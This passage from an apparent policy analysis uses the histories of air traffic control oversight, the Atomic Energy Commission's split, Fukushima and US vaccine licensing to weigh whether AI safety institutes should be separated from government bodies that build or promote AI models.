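New Zealand's provider also reported a downward trend, and the GAO concluded that safety had not eroded at any of the five, as the Flight Safety Foundation recounts. People the GAO interviewed said that safety regulation had improved once the regulator was in a separate organisation.

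These numbers are weak evidence for separation. Germany's provider became a company in 1993, Canada's took over in 1996 and Britain's was part-privatised in 2001, so none of the three series has a proper baseline from before the change. The Canadian rate fell by about 18%, but both periods compared were under Nav Canada. The GAO could not easily have found a better baseline, because some of the government departments that previously ran air traffic had not collected or published comparable data. The German and British figures are also raw counts, not adjusted for traffic, and only three of Germany's eight incidents in 2003 were attributable to the provider. The interviewees included safety specialists who worked for the providers and had reason to like the new arrangement. The GAO warned that its results did not apply to commercial providers in general, since it had chosen the five to illustrate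 certain features.

A later report by the Transportation Department's inspector general (DOT OIG), *There Are Significant Differences Between FAA and Foreign Countries' Processes*, examined Canada, Britain, Germany and France. In each country, the government had kept safety regulation and an independent, self-supporting provider ran air traffic. The report includes no safety figures. The inspector general thought comparison was difficult because the American system is larger and more complex, and because the foreign providers did not take on big modernisation programmes or much aviation research, as the FAA does.

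Even good before-and-after figures would be confounded, because most governments separated air traffic control for financial reasons, not to improve safety. Under government control, many services had obsolete equipment and no funds to replace it, and some had frozen controllers' wages. New Zealand's service was one of 14 state-owned enterprises that the government created in 1987 during a much wider economic reform. A service that left government could charge airlines directly, borrow for new equipment and close surplus offices. These changes could greatly reduce delays, as when NATS cut its average delay per flight from 2.70 minutes in 2002 to 0.74 in 2003.

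Air traffic providers tended to get a separate regulator, a steady income and better technology at about the same time. They were also adopting formal safety management systems, which ICAO required, with set procedures for finding and reducing risks. Any of these changes could have reduced the number of incidents. New radar displays, for example, would warn a controller of a conflict just as well if the regulator were part of the same organization.

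The commercial motive also creates a new danger, because a company funded by fees has a reason to spend less on safety when traffic falls. Several of the five providers had to find extra money during the airline slump of 2000–2003, but their safety indicators held up. This is mild evidence that outside regulators could cope with a provider under financial pressure. It is weaker evidence on whether an outside regulator does better than an inside one when the provider is a government body without that pressure.

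The GAO reported that some regulators had trouble recruiting and keeping people with the necessary skills after the split. This counts against premise 4, because a separate regulator has to compete with the provider for experts.

American proposals have also combined independent safety oversight with funding reform. A 1994 Clinton administration plan and two later House bills would have made air traffic control a self-funding corporation, with the FAA as its outside safety regulator. All three failed, the later two largely because business and private aviation groups opposed them. We can therefore infer little from these defeats about what Congress thought of independent oversight.

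### The collision near Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter and a regional jet collided half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents but has no power to issue orders, spent a year on the case. Its findings are the closest thing to a test of the separation between air traffic services and safety oversight inside the FAA.

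According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, the FAA had placed a helicopter route close to a runway approach path, failed to review such routes regularly, and failed to act on recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision. The air traffic system also relied too much on visual separation, in which pilots look out for other aircraft and keep clear of them, "in order to promote efficient traffic flow". An unsustainable rate of arrivals had been straining the control tower. This closely resembles the conflict Oster and Strong described, in which an organisation responsible for both capacity and safety gives up some safety for capacity without debating the trade-off in public.

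The NTSB found, in a passage of its final report quoted by FedScoop, that the Air Traffic Organization had "multiple opportunities to identify the risk" of a collision between aeroplanes and helicopters. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) also lists safety oversight among the systemic failures by the FAA and the Army. When investigators asked for more detail from a federal database on collision risks, the Air Traffic Organization declined to provide it and said it was worried about duplicating work, according to testimony in the Washington Examiner's *NTSB*.

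The missing route reviews are probably the strongest evidence against relying on an internal division between air traffic services and safety oversight. An FAA order already required annual reviews of helicopter route charts, yet the board had to recommend that the FAA make sure they were happening. Checking whether an operator does the reviews its own rules require is one of an overseer's simplest tasks, and it takes no fine judgement about spacing. An overseer with enough staff and authority should have noticed the missing reviews and made sure they were done.

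But it is hard to tell how much the overseers' position inside the FAA contributed to the failure. The NTSB's statement of causes and its 50 recommendations do not mention the Air Traffic Safety Oversight Service, so they do not establish whether that office missed the danger, raised it and was overruled, or lacked the staff to look for it. The accident also had causes that splitting the FAA would not have removed, such as the Army's failure to ensure that pilots understood the errors in their altimeters. And outside regulation does not prevent collisions by itself. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people, while under the control of Skyguide, a Swiss company that was already separate from its regulator.

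The board made 50 recommendations but did not propose taking air traffic control out of the FAA or creating a separate regulator. It asked the Department of Transportation to work with the FAA to convene an independent panel to review the safety culture of the Air Traffic Organization. It also asked the department's inspector general to audit the organisation's safety management and publish the results. The board evidently did not trust the FAA to examine its own air traffic service unaided.

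### Joining up the FAA

On 27 January 2026, the same day as the NTSB's final meeting on the collision, the FAA announced what it called the largest reorganisation in its history. The FAA (2026) said that a new safety oversight office would run one safety management system and one approach to risk for the whole agency. The oversight and certification work of the old aviation safety organisation went to a new unit under the deputy administrator, according to AIN's *FAA Reorg Creates SMS, AAM Units, Streamlines Activities* (2026). The Air Traffic Organization and the office that writes the rules both report to the Administrator.

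So the controllers and their overseers still ultimately report to the Administrator, and the air traffic service is now one level closer to the Administrator than its overseers are. The United States would have to rely on the exception in ICAO's guidance and show that its internal checks work even when the overseers want to take enforcement action against the service.

Bedford (2026), the FAA Administrator, drew a different lesson from the collision. He told the Senate in May that the problem had been "a failure to translate that data into action", not a lack of data. His remedy included removing internal divisions that hindered information sharing. This is a serious argument against firewalls, because a firewall may hold back a document about near misses over a river. A supporter of separation could reply that a good regulator has a legal right to the provider's data, so it can see them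 without being part of the same organisation. Investigators' trouble with the Air Traffic Organization suggests that this right would need to be strong.

### A service and a product

The FAA's experience supports a modest version of premise 3. An internal overseer that ultimately answers to the same boss as the operator can leave a known danger in place for years, and senior leaders may respond by joining the units more closely. The FAA's experience does not show that internal separation can never work, because the EU's rule, which requires separate decisions and bans instructions from a shared superior, is much stricter than anything the FAA has tried.

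Air traffic control is also a poor match for most of what AI safety institutes do, because it is a continuous service and not a product under test. Its regulator observes how an organisation behaves over many years and can count incidents per 100,000 aircraft movements to see whether the rate is rising. An AI institute tests each model for a limited time and has no comparable rate of dangerous failures to track.

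Air traffic services are a closer match for a government that both runs an AI service and oversees it. With Genai, Japan's chatbot service for civil servants, a digital agency could face the same temptations as an air traffic agency, because it would have to answer for both how many people used the service and how safely it worked. An institute that tests a private company's model is more like the FAA when it certifies new aircraft, which it does not build.

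AI models are also easier to compare than air traffic services. Only one organisation controls a given piece of airspace at a time, so nobody can run a rival next to it. An institute can give a state-built model and several commercial ones the same test, and outsiders can repeat the test if the institute publishes it. Bias towards the institute's own model would then be easier to catch than an aviation regulator's bias towards its own air traffic service. This advantage shrinks when the institute keeps details of its methods secret, as UK AISI does.

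Most AI institutes also lack the power to punish, which is what makes separation so important to ICAO. Its strictest condition covers what happens when a regulator tries to punish the air traffic service. An institute that can only publish and advise is more like the NTSB, which is completely separate from the FAA. The NTSB found that the FAA had still not carried out some of the NTSB's earlier recommendations, including one on equipment that shows pilots where nearby aircraft are. Moving an AI evaluator out of a ministry would not by itself make anyone act on its findings.

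One of ICAO's rules could easily be applied to AI. It says that the regulator should approve, certify and monitor a state service provider as though it were a non-governmental body. A government that trained its own model could likewise require its institute to use the same tests and thresholds for that model as for a company's, and to publish on the same terms. The model's builders and evaluators would still report to the same minister, but any special treatment would breach a written rule, which staff could cite if asked for a favour.

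## Promoting and regulating nuclear power in one agency

For two decades, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) developed nuclear reactors, promoted them and decided which were safe enough to run. It had a larger stake in its own safety decisions than any air traffic agency, and it spent years trying to keep these jobs separate without giving any of them up. Its record is therefore a test of premise 3 of the separation argument, that separating jobs within an organization does not cure a conflict of interest.

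### How one agency got three jobs

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946, mainly to make nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made commercial nuclear power possible and also required the AEC to encourage the new industry and regulate its safety. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992) is the fullest account of what followed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which inherited the AEC's regulatory work, sponsored the book but left the conclusions to Walker.

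The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) owned national laboratories, subsidised early reactors and persuaded utilities to adopt nuclear power. It also stretched its licensing categories to help utilities. Until Congress changed the law in 1970, it licensed commercial plants as research facilities, which spared their owners an antitrust review. The AEC argued that nobody had enough operating experience to prove the plants' "practical value", while telling the public that nuclear power was ready for commercial use.

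Regulation was a small part of the agency's work. The agency had 540 regulatory staff out of about 7,000 employees in 1971, and its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, estimated in 1967 that the commissioners spent a sixth of their time on regulation. Some officials worried more about too much regulation than too little. Willard Libby, a commissioner, warned in 1955 that "unnecessary regulation" might stop nuclear power before it got started.

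The AEC and its overseers in Congress, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, considered creating a separate regulator but decided against it. They thought there were too few nuclear engineers to staff two agencies, and that a regulator cut off from research would not understand a technology that was changing so fast. People who want AI institutes to build AI systems as well as test them now make much the same argument. AEC officials expected these reasons to stop applying eventually, and kept predicting that a separate agency might be appropriate "in five or ten years". In 1970 Seaborg and the head of regulation, Harold Price, remarked that the AEC had been saying so since 1955.

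### Walls inside the commission

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and Congress added barriers between promoting and regulating nuclear power one at a time. The first came after the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, was more cautious about an advanced reactor than the AEC's own staff. Congress responded in 1957 by establishing the committee in law, requiring it to review every plant, and requiring the AEC to make the committee's advice public.

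In 1961 the commissioners removed Price and his staff from the supervision of the general manager, who ran the agency day to day, and had Price report directly to them. But the commissioners remained responsible for both promotion and safety, so the two were separated only below the top level of the agency, as they later were at the Federal Aviation Administration. From 1962, boards with a majority of outsiders held the public hearings on construction permits. The AEC also barred staff who had worked on a contested case from discussing it privately with the board or the commissioners.

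In 1963 the AEC's regulators moved from headquarters in Germantown, Maryland, to a building 18 miles away in Bethesda. Walker calls the move symbolic of the attempt to keep regulation separate from promotion, but its direct cause was a shortage of office space. The distance protected the regulators from interference but also made them easier to ignore. Other AEC offices saw regulation as a backwater that might interfere with their own programmes, and it suited them to have the regulators isolated, few in number and overworked.

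In 1968 the AEC again considered moving regulation to a separate agency. Its general counsel, Joseph Hennessey, told the commissioners that a separate agency would offer "maximum objectivity and impartiality" in judging reactor safety, but that it could burden the AEC's development programmes. The commissioners instead created an appeal panel, which in 1969 took over some of the licensing appeals they would otherwise have decided. They kept the right to review any panel decision that conflicted with their policy.

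None of this persuaded the public. Price complained in January 1971 that people saw no difference between his staff, the outside experts, the hearing boards and the commissioners, and considered them all "part of the nuclear power promotional effort". His complaint is good evidence for the half of premise 2 about trust, because he ran the unit that the agency's internal walls should have made credible.

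The regulators could still resist pressure, despite the AEC's stake in nuclear power. In December 1962 the New York utility Consolidated Edison applied to build the world's largest power reactor in Queens, about a mile and a half from Central Park. Reactor manufacturers and utilities wanted sites close to their customers, and some people within the AEC also opposed the regulators. The regulators held out, and the agency ended up keeping reactors out of heavily populated areas, although it never adopted a formal rule.

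### The emergency cooling dispute

A reactor core keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency core cooling system has to flood the core before the fuel melts. The AEC had counted on the containment building to hold in the radioactivity if the core melted anyway. By 1966 its experts realised that the molten core of a large reactor might breach the building, so preventing a release of radioactivity depended on emergency cooling.

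The regulators needed experiments to find out whether it would work, but Milton Shaw, the head of the AEC's reactor development division, controlled the research. He was also responsible for the breeder, a reactor designed to make more fuel than it consumes, which the commissioners and the Joint Committee wanted quickly. When money became tight, Shaw cut safety research on light-water reactors, the type that utilities were buying, and spent more on breeder safety. Spending on light-water research fell from over $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million a year between 1968 and 1971.

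In late 1970 researchers in Idaho ran four small tests on a model core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. They heated the model electrically, let the cooling water escape through a break and injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure kept about 90% of the emergency coolant from reaching the core, and it flowed out through the same break. The model had a single cooling loop, whereas commercial reactors had two to four, so the tests did not prove that real systems would fail. But the results surprised the researchers and cast doubt on the calculations that manufacturers and regulators relied on. Separate tests at Oak Ridge National Laboratory indicated that the metal cladding around the fuel could turn brittle at lower temperatures than manufacturers claimed.

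The AEC tried to keep the results to itself. It did not tell the Joint Committee until two members had heard about the problem on a visit to Idaho. The *Washington Post* published the story on 26 May 1971. On 19 June, before its task force had finished, the AEC issued interim rules that limited the cladding temperature to 2,300°F in an accident. Walker concludes that it hurried mainly for political reasons. More than 50 plant applications were under review, the Joint Committee was about to hold hearings on slow licensing, and President Nixon had just endorsed the breeder.

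Some of the AEC's own experts thought the rules unsound. Several members of the task force considered the computer programs behind the rules unproven. William Cottrell, who ran the nuclear safety programme at Oak Ridge, passed on his staff's worry that the cladding might become brittle even below 2,300 degrees. Meanwhile, the AEC was losing the researchers who could have settled the question. The chairman of the task force learned that eight of the 12 researchers supporting the main cooling experiment in Idaho would lose their jobs unless more money arrived. The cause was budget cuts, and there is no sign that the AEC was punishing anyone.

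The AEC then held a public hearing on the rules from January 1972 to July 1973. Its outside advisory committee did not take part. In *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing*, Siess (1972) told the AEC's chairman that the committee would give the public only written consensus reports, and that none of its members or staff should take part personally. As a result, nobody at the hearing could ask a member where the committee had disagreed. Several Oak Ridge researchers did testify about their doubts.

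Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge, lost his post in 1973. He later recalled that Chet Holifield of the Joint Committee had told him that if he was concerned about reactor safety, it might be time to leave nuclear energy. Weinberg had also argued with the AEC over which type of breeder to develop, so safety may not have been the only reason for his removal. In December 1973 the AEC adopted final rules that lowered the limit to 2,200 degrees, which suggests that the dissenters were at least partly right.

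### What the dual role explains

Only some of these failures follow from the AEC's conflicting duties. Its preference for the breeder is the clearest example, because a body that only regulated would have had no new reactor to favour over the safety of existing ones. The secrecy and the rushed rules are also consistent with the conflict, although an agency without a promotional duty might well hide an embarrassing result too.

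The main cooling experiment, a test reactor called LOFT, was delayed for more ordinary reasons. The AEC was unhappy with how its contractor managed the project. In 1967 the AEC changed the experiment's purpose, with the regulators' support, and the redesign nearly halted construction for two years. Shaw then insisted on strict quality standards, which the contractor thought excessive for a reactor that would deliberately be put through an accident. The White House was holding down spending because of the Vietnam War and new social programmes, and reactor manufacturers would not pay for research they considered unnecessary. A separate regulator would have faced the same spending limits and the same refusal from manufacturers.

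The shortage of regulators is also hard to blame on the agency's promotional role alone. Between 1965 and 1970, the regulatory staff grew by about 50%, while its licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600%. Seaborg personally asked Nixon for money to hire more regulators but got little. His request suggests that the agency was not deliberately understaffing its regulatory side.

Combining research with licensing created a difficulty for the AEC. Budget officials asked why it needed more money for safety research when it was already licensing reactors as safe. The AEC replied that a construction permit was not permission to operate, and that many safety questions remained open. This answer was reasonable but awkward for an agency that was also reassuring the public. An AI institute that had certified a model might have similar trouble asking for money to study that model's unknown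 risks.

### The split of 1974

By 1973 the AEC itself was asking for a legal separation. That June, President Nixon proposed moving its licensing and regulation to a new commission and building an energy research administration mainly from its research and development work (Congressional Research Service, 1973). President Ford signed a version of this plan, the Energy Reorganization Act, on 11 October 1974. About 2,000 AEC employees went to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in January 1975, and about 6,300 went to the research administration, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

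Conflict of interest was one reason for the split. Senator Abraham Ribicoff, a primary sponsor, said it was "clearly not in the public interest" to leave development and regulation with one agency. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, which had campaigned on emergency cooling in 1971, quotes him in an opinion article in The Hill, *Conflicts of interest surrounding nuclear laws could undermine US safety*. But the Senate Committee on Government Operations (1974) said the purpose of its bill was "more efficient management", and the energy crisis had convinced many officials that one agency should handle research on all kinds of energy.

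Supporters of nuclear power also backed the split. Holifield, one of its strongest advocates in Congress, sponsored the bill that Ford signed, according to the White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974). *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), the official history, covers the two successor agencies up to the early 1980s, when both survived efforts to dismantle them. The Department of Energy (2025) introduced the book as an account of the "various factors" behind the AEC's abolition. Because Congress had other reasons to pass the Act, it is weaker evidence for separating promotion from regulation than it first appears.

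A separate regulator did not prevent the worst accident at an American commercial reactor. In March 1979, about half the core melted at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Our History*. The AEC had granted the construction permit and the NRC the operating licence, so the accident counts against both arrangements. The presidential commission that investigated found evidence that the AEC's promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC, which had started with the AEC's regulatory staff and their habits.

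### Japan before Fukushima

Japan kept promotion and regulation together for much longer. Before 2011, its nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which was responsible for the country's energy supply and promoted nuclear power.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. An independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament reported in July 2012 that the accident was man-made, and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO. It found that the safety agency and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the site could cause a total loss of power. The agency also knew that TEPCO had taken no precautions, but did not order any.

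The parliamentary commission thought the regulators lacked independence from the companies as well as from the ministry, so part of the problem was capture. TEPCO knew far more about its plants than the officials did, and this would have been true wherever the officials worked. The commission warned that replacing people or renaming institutions would not solve the problem. Fukushima supports premise 2, since the agency failed to act on a known danger, but nobody can say how much of that failure came from its place in the ministry. In 2012 Japan replaced the agency with a Nuclear Regulation Authority under the Ministry of the Environment.

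Japan already had a treaty duty to separate the two functions. Article 8(2) of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994, requires each country to take appropriate steps to ensure "an effective separation" between the functions of its regulator and those of any body "concerned with the promotion or utilization of nuclear energy". Because the article applies to functions, it does not plainly forbid putting a regulator inside a ministry that promotes nuclear power, and Japan had such a regulator for years while it was a party to the convention. Like the aviation rules, the article lets a government argue that internal separation works. Fukushima is a reason to doubt that argument when the government concerned makes it.

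### The case for a regulator that counts the benefits

Jack Devanney, an engineer who campaigns for cheaper nuclear power, does not think that splitting the AEC was an improvement. He argues that any hazardous but useful technology needs a balance between safety and cost. People blame a safety regulator for an accident, but not for a power station that was never built or for the harm from the coal burned instead. He recalls an Indonesian official who said he did not care about the problems with coal because he was a nuclear regulator. If a regulator charged only with safety has the final say, Devanney argues, it will keep adding requirements until nobody can afford to build.

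Devanney would prefer the market to decide how much safety is enough, through a well-defined system of compensation. If a government agency has to decide, he wants the same agency to be responsible for providing the power, and he accepts that others will call this a conflict of interest. His evidence is that the AEC's plants of the late 1960s produced some of the cheapest electricity ever generated and harmed no member of the public. In the 1970s, France's nominal regulator was part of the industry ministry, and the state utility effectively set its own standards. France had almost entirely decarbonised its electricity before it established a fully independent regulator in 2006. Japan built about 60 reactors under its old system, taking less than four years on average for each.

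The point about incentives is sound and would apply to an AI institute with the power to block a model. Officials would hear about any disaster caused by a model they had approved, but probably never from the patients whom a delayed model could have helped.

The historical evidence is much less convincing. The plants that the AEC licensed ran for most of their lives under the NRC, so their safety record reflects both agencies' regulation. The AEC also regulated plants for too short a time to reveal a small risk. Suppose American plants had run for 200 reactor-years by the time Congress abolished the AEC, and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident every year. The chance of no serious accident would still have been about 82%.

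Slow licensing also began before the split. By 1970 the AEC was taking more than 18 months on average to issue a construction permit, and one utility executive called the process "a modern day Spanish Inquisition". In 1968 a congressman suggested to an industry audience, half in jest, abolishing the AEC's outside safety committee, and received a standing ovation. The AEC had strong reasons to favour nuclear power, but it was still slow because the applications were numerous, complicated and often incomplete.

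Japan's experience weakens Devanney's argument even more. He concedes that if a regulator gives safety too little weight, the public may reject the technology and lose its benefits. This is roughly what happened after Fukushima, when Japan shut down all its reactors and kept most of them closed for years.

President Trump adopted part of the same argument in May 2025. His executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), says that the United States authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were later completed, but only two since then that have entered commercial operation. The comparison does not isolate the effect of separation. The NRC opened in January 1975, so the earlier period includes its first few years. From the mid-1970s utilities also faced slower growth in electricity demand and high interest rates,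 and after Three Mile Island few wanted a new reactor.

Even if a regulator should consider the cost of delay, it can do so without owning or promoting reactors. Legislators can require it to weigh costs, meet deadlines for its decisions, and publish the estimated cost of each new requirement. These measures would correct the incentives that worry Devanney without giving the regulator a product to defend. In the United States, Congress and the President have gone further than this.

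### Promotion and approval since 2024

In 2024 Congress required the NRC to license and regulate efficiently, in a way that does not "unnecessarily limit" nuclear power or its benefits to society. Lyman had opposed similar wording in an earlier House bill, arguing that it would let promotional considerations override safety decisions and might breach the Convention on Nuclear Safety. His fear seems exaggerated if the wording only means that the NRC should avoid pointless delay, which a safety regulator can do without favouring anyone.

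Trump's order goes further. It makes facilitating nuclear power part of the NRC's mission, alongside ensuring reactor safety, and requires the NRC to consider the benefits to the economy and national security when it licenses reactors. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) describes the aim as balancing safety concerns against those benefits. The order also tells the NRC to:

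- decide on any new reactor within 18 months, with caps on the hourly fees it can recover if it takes longer;
- cut its staff, although some units, such as new reactor licensing, may grow;
- reduce the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the minimum that the law requires;
- revise its regulations, guided by a national policy of raising nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050.

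The capacity target most resembles the AEC's old duty to promote nuclear power. An official who has to weigh benefits can reject a poor design and still do the job well. But if the agency also has to help quadruple nuclear capacity, every rejection counts against the agency. The order gave the NRC until late November 2026 to complete the new rules. The work had high priority. During a lapse in government funding in 2025, the NRC stopped normal operations but continued essential work under the order, according to a notice on its web page for the history by Wellock and Boyle.

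The order also requires the NRC to offer a faster route to approval for reactor designs that the Department of Energy or the Department of Defense has tested and shown to work safely. The NRC may review only the risks that arise from the new use, not those the other department has already addressed. The Department of Energy inherited the AEC's job of developing and promoting reactors, so when it has tested a design, the agency that promotes reactors would judge those risks in place of the regulator.

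Trump signed three other nuclear orders on the same day. Their goals include having ten large reactors under construction by 2030 and building reactors on military installations, according to National Law Review's *White House Publishes Executive Orders Aimed at Accelerating Nuclear Energy*. One of the orders told the Department of Energy to authorise test reactors outside its national laboratories and aim to start up at least three by 4 July 2026. The department therefore both promotes nuclear technology and decides whether these reactors are safe enough to run, the same two roles the AEC once had.

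The United States has not recreated the AEC. The NRC is still a separate body that builds nothing, and a company needs an NRC licence to sell power from an ordinary commercial reactor. But a separate regulator offers less protection than it seems to if the government can tell it to promote the industry or to accept a promoter's tests. Even with its own head and budget, an AI institute would be in a similar position if it had to rely on a ministry's tests of the ministry's own model and examine only what had changed since. It might then never look for faults that the ministry had missed.

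## Conflicts of interest in vaccine and drug licensing

In June 1969 the US government licensed a rubella vaccine that used a virus strain developed by its own licensing office, the Division of Biologics Standards at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The Atomic Energy Commission had promoted reactors that companies designed and sold, but the division judged its own staff's invention alongside rival vaccines. This makes it the closest historical match to an AI institute that trains a model for public use and also certifies it.

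Vaccine research and licensing in the United States developed in the same laboratory. Its founder, Joseph Kinyoun, argued in 1895 that "competent and disinterested persons" should make and test any serum for sale, according to *From the Laboratory of Hygiene to CBER*, a history of American vaccine regulation. Kinyoun had learned in Paris to make diphtheria antitoxin, and he prepared it for the government's hospital service. In 1901, 13 children in St Louis died after receiving antitoxin contaminated with tetanus. The next year Congress put Kinyoun's old laboratory in charge of regulating vaccines and serums. The laboratory later became NIH, which remained the regulator until 1972.

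### The Cutter incident

On 12 April 1955, researchers announced that a large trial of Jonas Salk's polio vaccine had succeeded, and that same day the government licensed six companies to make it. A small NIH unit, the Laboratory of Biologics Control, handled licensing at the time. Salk's vaccine contained poliovirus treated with formaldehyde, which was meant to kill all of it. Two weeks later, doctors reported polio in children who had received vaccine made by Cutter Laboratories, one of the six companies. Live virus in the vaccine paralysed about 164 people and killed 10, according to DocsTeach's *Press Release Statement by the President about the Polio Vaccine Situation*, though counts vary.

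The laboratory had released most batches after reading the manufacturers' records. The Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955) acknowledged that the laboratory had tested only about half of them for live virus in cell cultures, and only six in monkeys. Companies had to report on the batches they wanted to sell but not on those they had thrown away, so the laboratory did not know how often live virus survived the treatment. It did have some warning, because two of the first six batches it tested had failed before the 1954 trial.

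The laboratory had helped to write the production standards, which drew largely on Salk's experience, and to test the vaccine for the trial. This gave it a stake in the vaccine, though a smaller one than if it had invented it. Most of the known causes of the incident were technical. *The Cutter Incident* (Treanor, 2006), a review of Paul Offit's history of the case, lists a treatment process that manufacturers did not fully understand, insensitive tests, a very virulent strain of virus and a change of filters. Cutter had followed the available guidelines, and its batches had passed the recommended tests. An independent licensing office using the same tests would probably have released them too.

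The Public Health Service, NIH's parent, investigated the disaster itself. After four months it reported "fundamental weaknesses" in its own safety tests rather than putting all the blame on Cutter, according to Time's *Cutter Verdict*. An agency that reviews its own work can admit fault, at least when the evidence is as hard to dispute as a polio outbreak.

The reforms made testing stricter, but they also brought the testers closer to the vaccine manufacturers. In June 1955 the Surgeon General moved the laboratory out of a research institute and turned it into the Division of Biologics Standards, partly so that its staff could concentrate on research relevant to their job. According to the National Library of Medicine, the new division was to have more researchers. The division posted six scientists to the manufacturers' plants to help with production and testing, and Salk joined a committee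 that recommended which batches of his vaccine to release. Officials evidently thought the laboratory had known too little about making vaccines, a problem that more distance from the manufacturers would not have solved.

### The division's own rubella vaccine

Rubella is usually mild, but it can kill or badly damage a fetus. An epidemic in 1964 and 1965 caused an estimated 12.5 million cases in the United States and left about 20,000 babies with birth defects, according to *Past as Prologue*, which compares the rubella and Covid-19 vaccination programmes. The division's director, Roderick Murray, had already hired Paul Parkman, one of the scientists who first isolated the virus, to start a rubella programme. Parkman and his colleague Harry Meyer weakened the virus by growing it in 77 successive cultures of monkey kidney cells. They gave the resulting strain, HPV-77, to 34 children. None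 developed rubella, and none passed the virus to their 30 unvaccinated playmates.

The division was open about this work. According to the National Library of Medicine, Murray said in a 1967 booklet that one of the division's purposes was to "develop new immunizing agents". Several of his staff had received cash awards for the rubella vaccine the year before. The library says such awards were not unusual but were "poor optics" for a regulator. It adds that by the late 1960s some of the division's staff were worried that the same scientists developed and regulated vaccines.

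Several groups were racing to finish a vaccine before the next epidemic, which virologists expected in early 1970. Time's *Rubella Vaccines* reported that HPV-77 was the front runner and had been tested on more than 20,000 people. The division gave Merck the first licence in June 1969, for a version of HPV-77 grown in duck embryo cells. By the end of 1970, a version grown in dog kidney cells and a rival strain, Cendehill, were also licensed in the United States. Two of the three licensed vaccines therefore came from the division's own strain.

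A fourth vaccine, RA 27/3, turned out to be better. Stanley Plotkin developed it at the Wistar Institute in Philadelphia. It had a European licence by 1970, but the United States did not license it until 1979. *Past as Prologue* reports that in outbreaks RA 27/3 protected more than 95% of recipients, compared with 65% to 94% for Merck's HPV-77. Merck switched to Plotkin's strain in 1979, according to MIDRP, an American military research programme on infectious diseases.

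The regulator's own strain was licensed first, and a better one was licensed ten years later. This fits the favouritism that premise 2 of the separation argument predicts, but most of it has other possible explanations. Cendehill, a direct competitor of HPV-77, also got a licence. Much of the evidence for RA 27/3 came from outbreaks after 1969, so reviewers could not have used it in 1969. Plotkin grew RA 27/3 in human cells, which American regulators were slow to accept for any vaccine. The FDA, not the division, was in charge for seven of the ten years.

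A regulator's product might also change which products companies submit for licensing. Merck had been working on its own strain before its head of vaccine research, Maurice Hilleman, adopted a new one. History of Vaccines' *Maurice Hilleman, PhD* dates the change to 1967. Merck may simply have preferred the new strain. But if a company dropped its own candidate because it expected the regulator's to be licensed more easily, the licensing record wouldn't show it, because the regulator would not have rejected anything.

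The division's work on live polio vaccines is a useful comparison because it had no candidate of its own among them. It tested three rival sets of virus strains, and Albert Sabin's did best in tests for damage to the nervous system. Plotkin had worked on one of the losing sets, yet in *Life in vaccine science*, a 2017 interview, he accepted the result and credited Sabin with very thorough work. The division would have found it much harder to run a comparison of rubella vaccines that the losers trusted. Its rubella record shows that it had a stake and that people noticed, but only suggests that the stake affected a licence.

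### What the congressional auditors found

J. Anthony Morris, a scientist at the division, argued that there was no reliable proof that influenza vaccines worked, according to the Bangor Daily News' *Vaccine expert J. Anthony Morris dies at 95* (2014). He also complained about how the division was run. His claims led Senator Abraham Ribicoff, who later sponsored the break-up of the Atomic Energy Commission, to open an investigation in October 1971, the National Library of Medicine reports. Ribicoff had already asked Congress's auditors, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), to examine the division.

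In *Problems Involving The Effectiveness Of Vaccines* (1972), GAO auditors found that the division had often ignored its own standards. Of 221 batches of influenza vaccine that the division released between 1966 and 1968, 130 were weaker than the standard required. The manufacturers' own tests had shown the problem in 115 of the 130, but the division's laboratory staff had recorded 82 of those 115 as satisfactory.

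One batch, released in January 1966, contained six strains. The figures below give each strain's strength as a percentage of a reference vaccine, which a batch normally had to match.

| Strains in the batch | Manufacturer's test | Division's test |
|---|---|---|
| One | 19% | Over 300% |
| Three | At least 100% | Below 20% |
| One | At least 100% | About 50% |
| One | At least 100% | Not tested |

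The division passed this batch on the basis of its own test, although four of the five strains it tested had failed. In September 1967 it relied instead on the manufacturer's test to pass another batch. That test put all three strains at 100% or more, while the division's own test put them at 0.8%, 15% and 12%. An examiner who chooses between two unreliable tests after seeing the results can pass almost any batch.

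The division said in its defence that it had not applied the standard strictly in 1967 and 1968 because the test, which used mice, gave erratic results. That is a fair reason to doubt the result for any single batch, but when the head of the testing laboratory later used a better test on 55 of the weak batches, 48 still failed. He had warned Murray in July 1968 against letting companies "make and sell poor influenza vaccines for another season".

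The auditors also found that most doctors did not regard 75 of the division's 263 licensed products as effective. All 75 were licensed before 1962, when Congress began to require proof that drugs worked. The department's lawyers thought the division could apply that requirement to vaccines if the Secretary delegated the power. But Murray wrote in 1969 that he was "quite reluctant to request such a delegation" because it would help people who wanted to merge his division with the FDA. This is the clearest evidence of a motive in the auditors' report, and it suggests that Murray was protecting the division's survival rather than its inventions.

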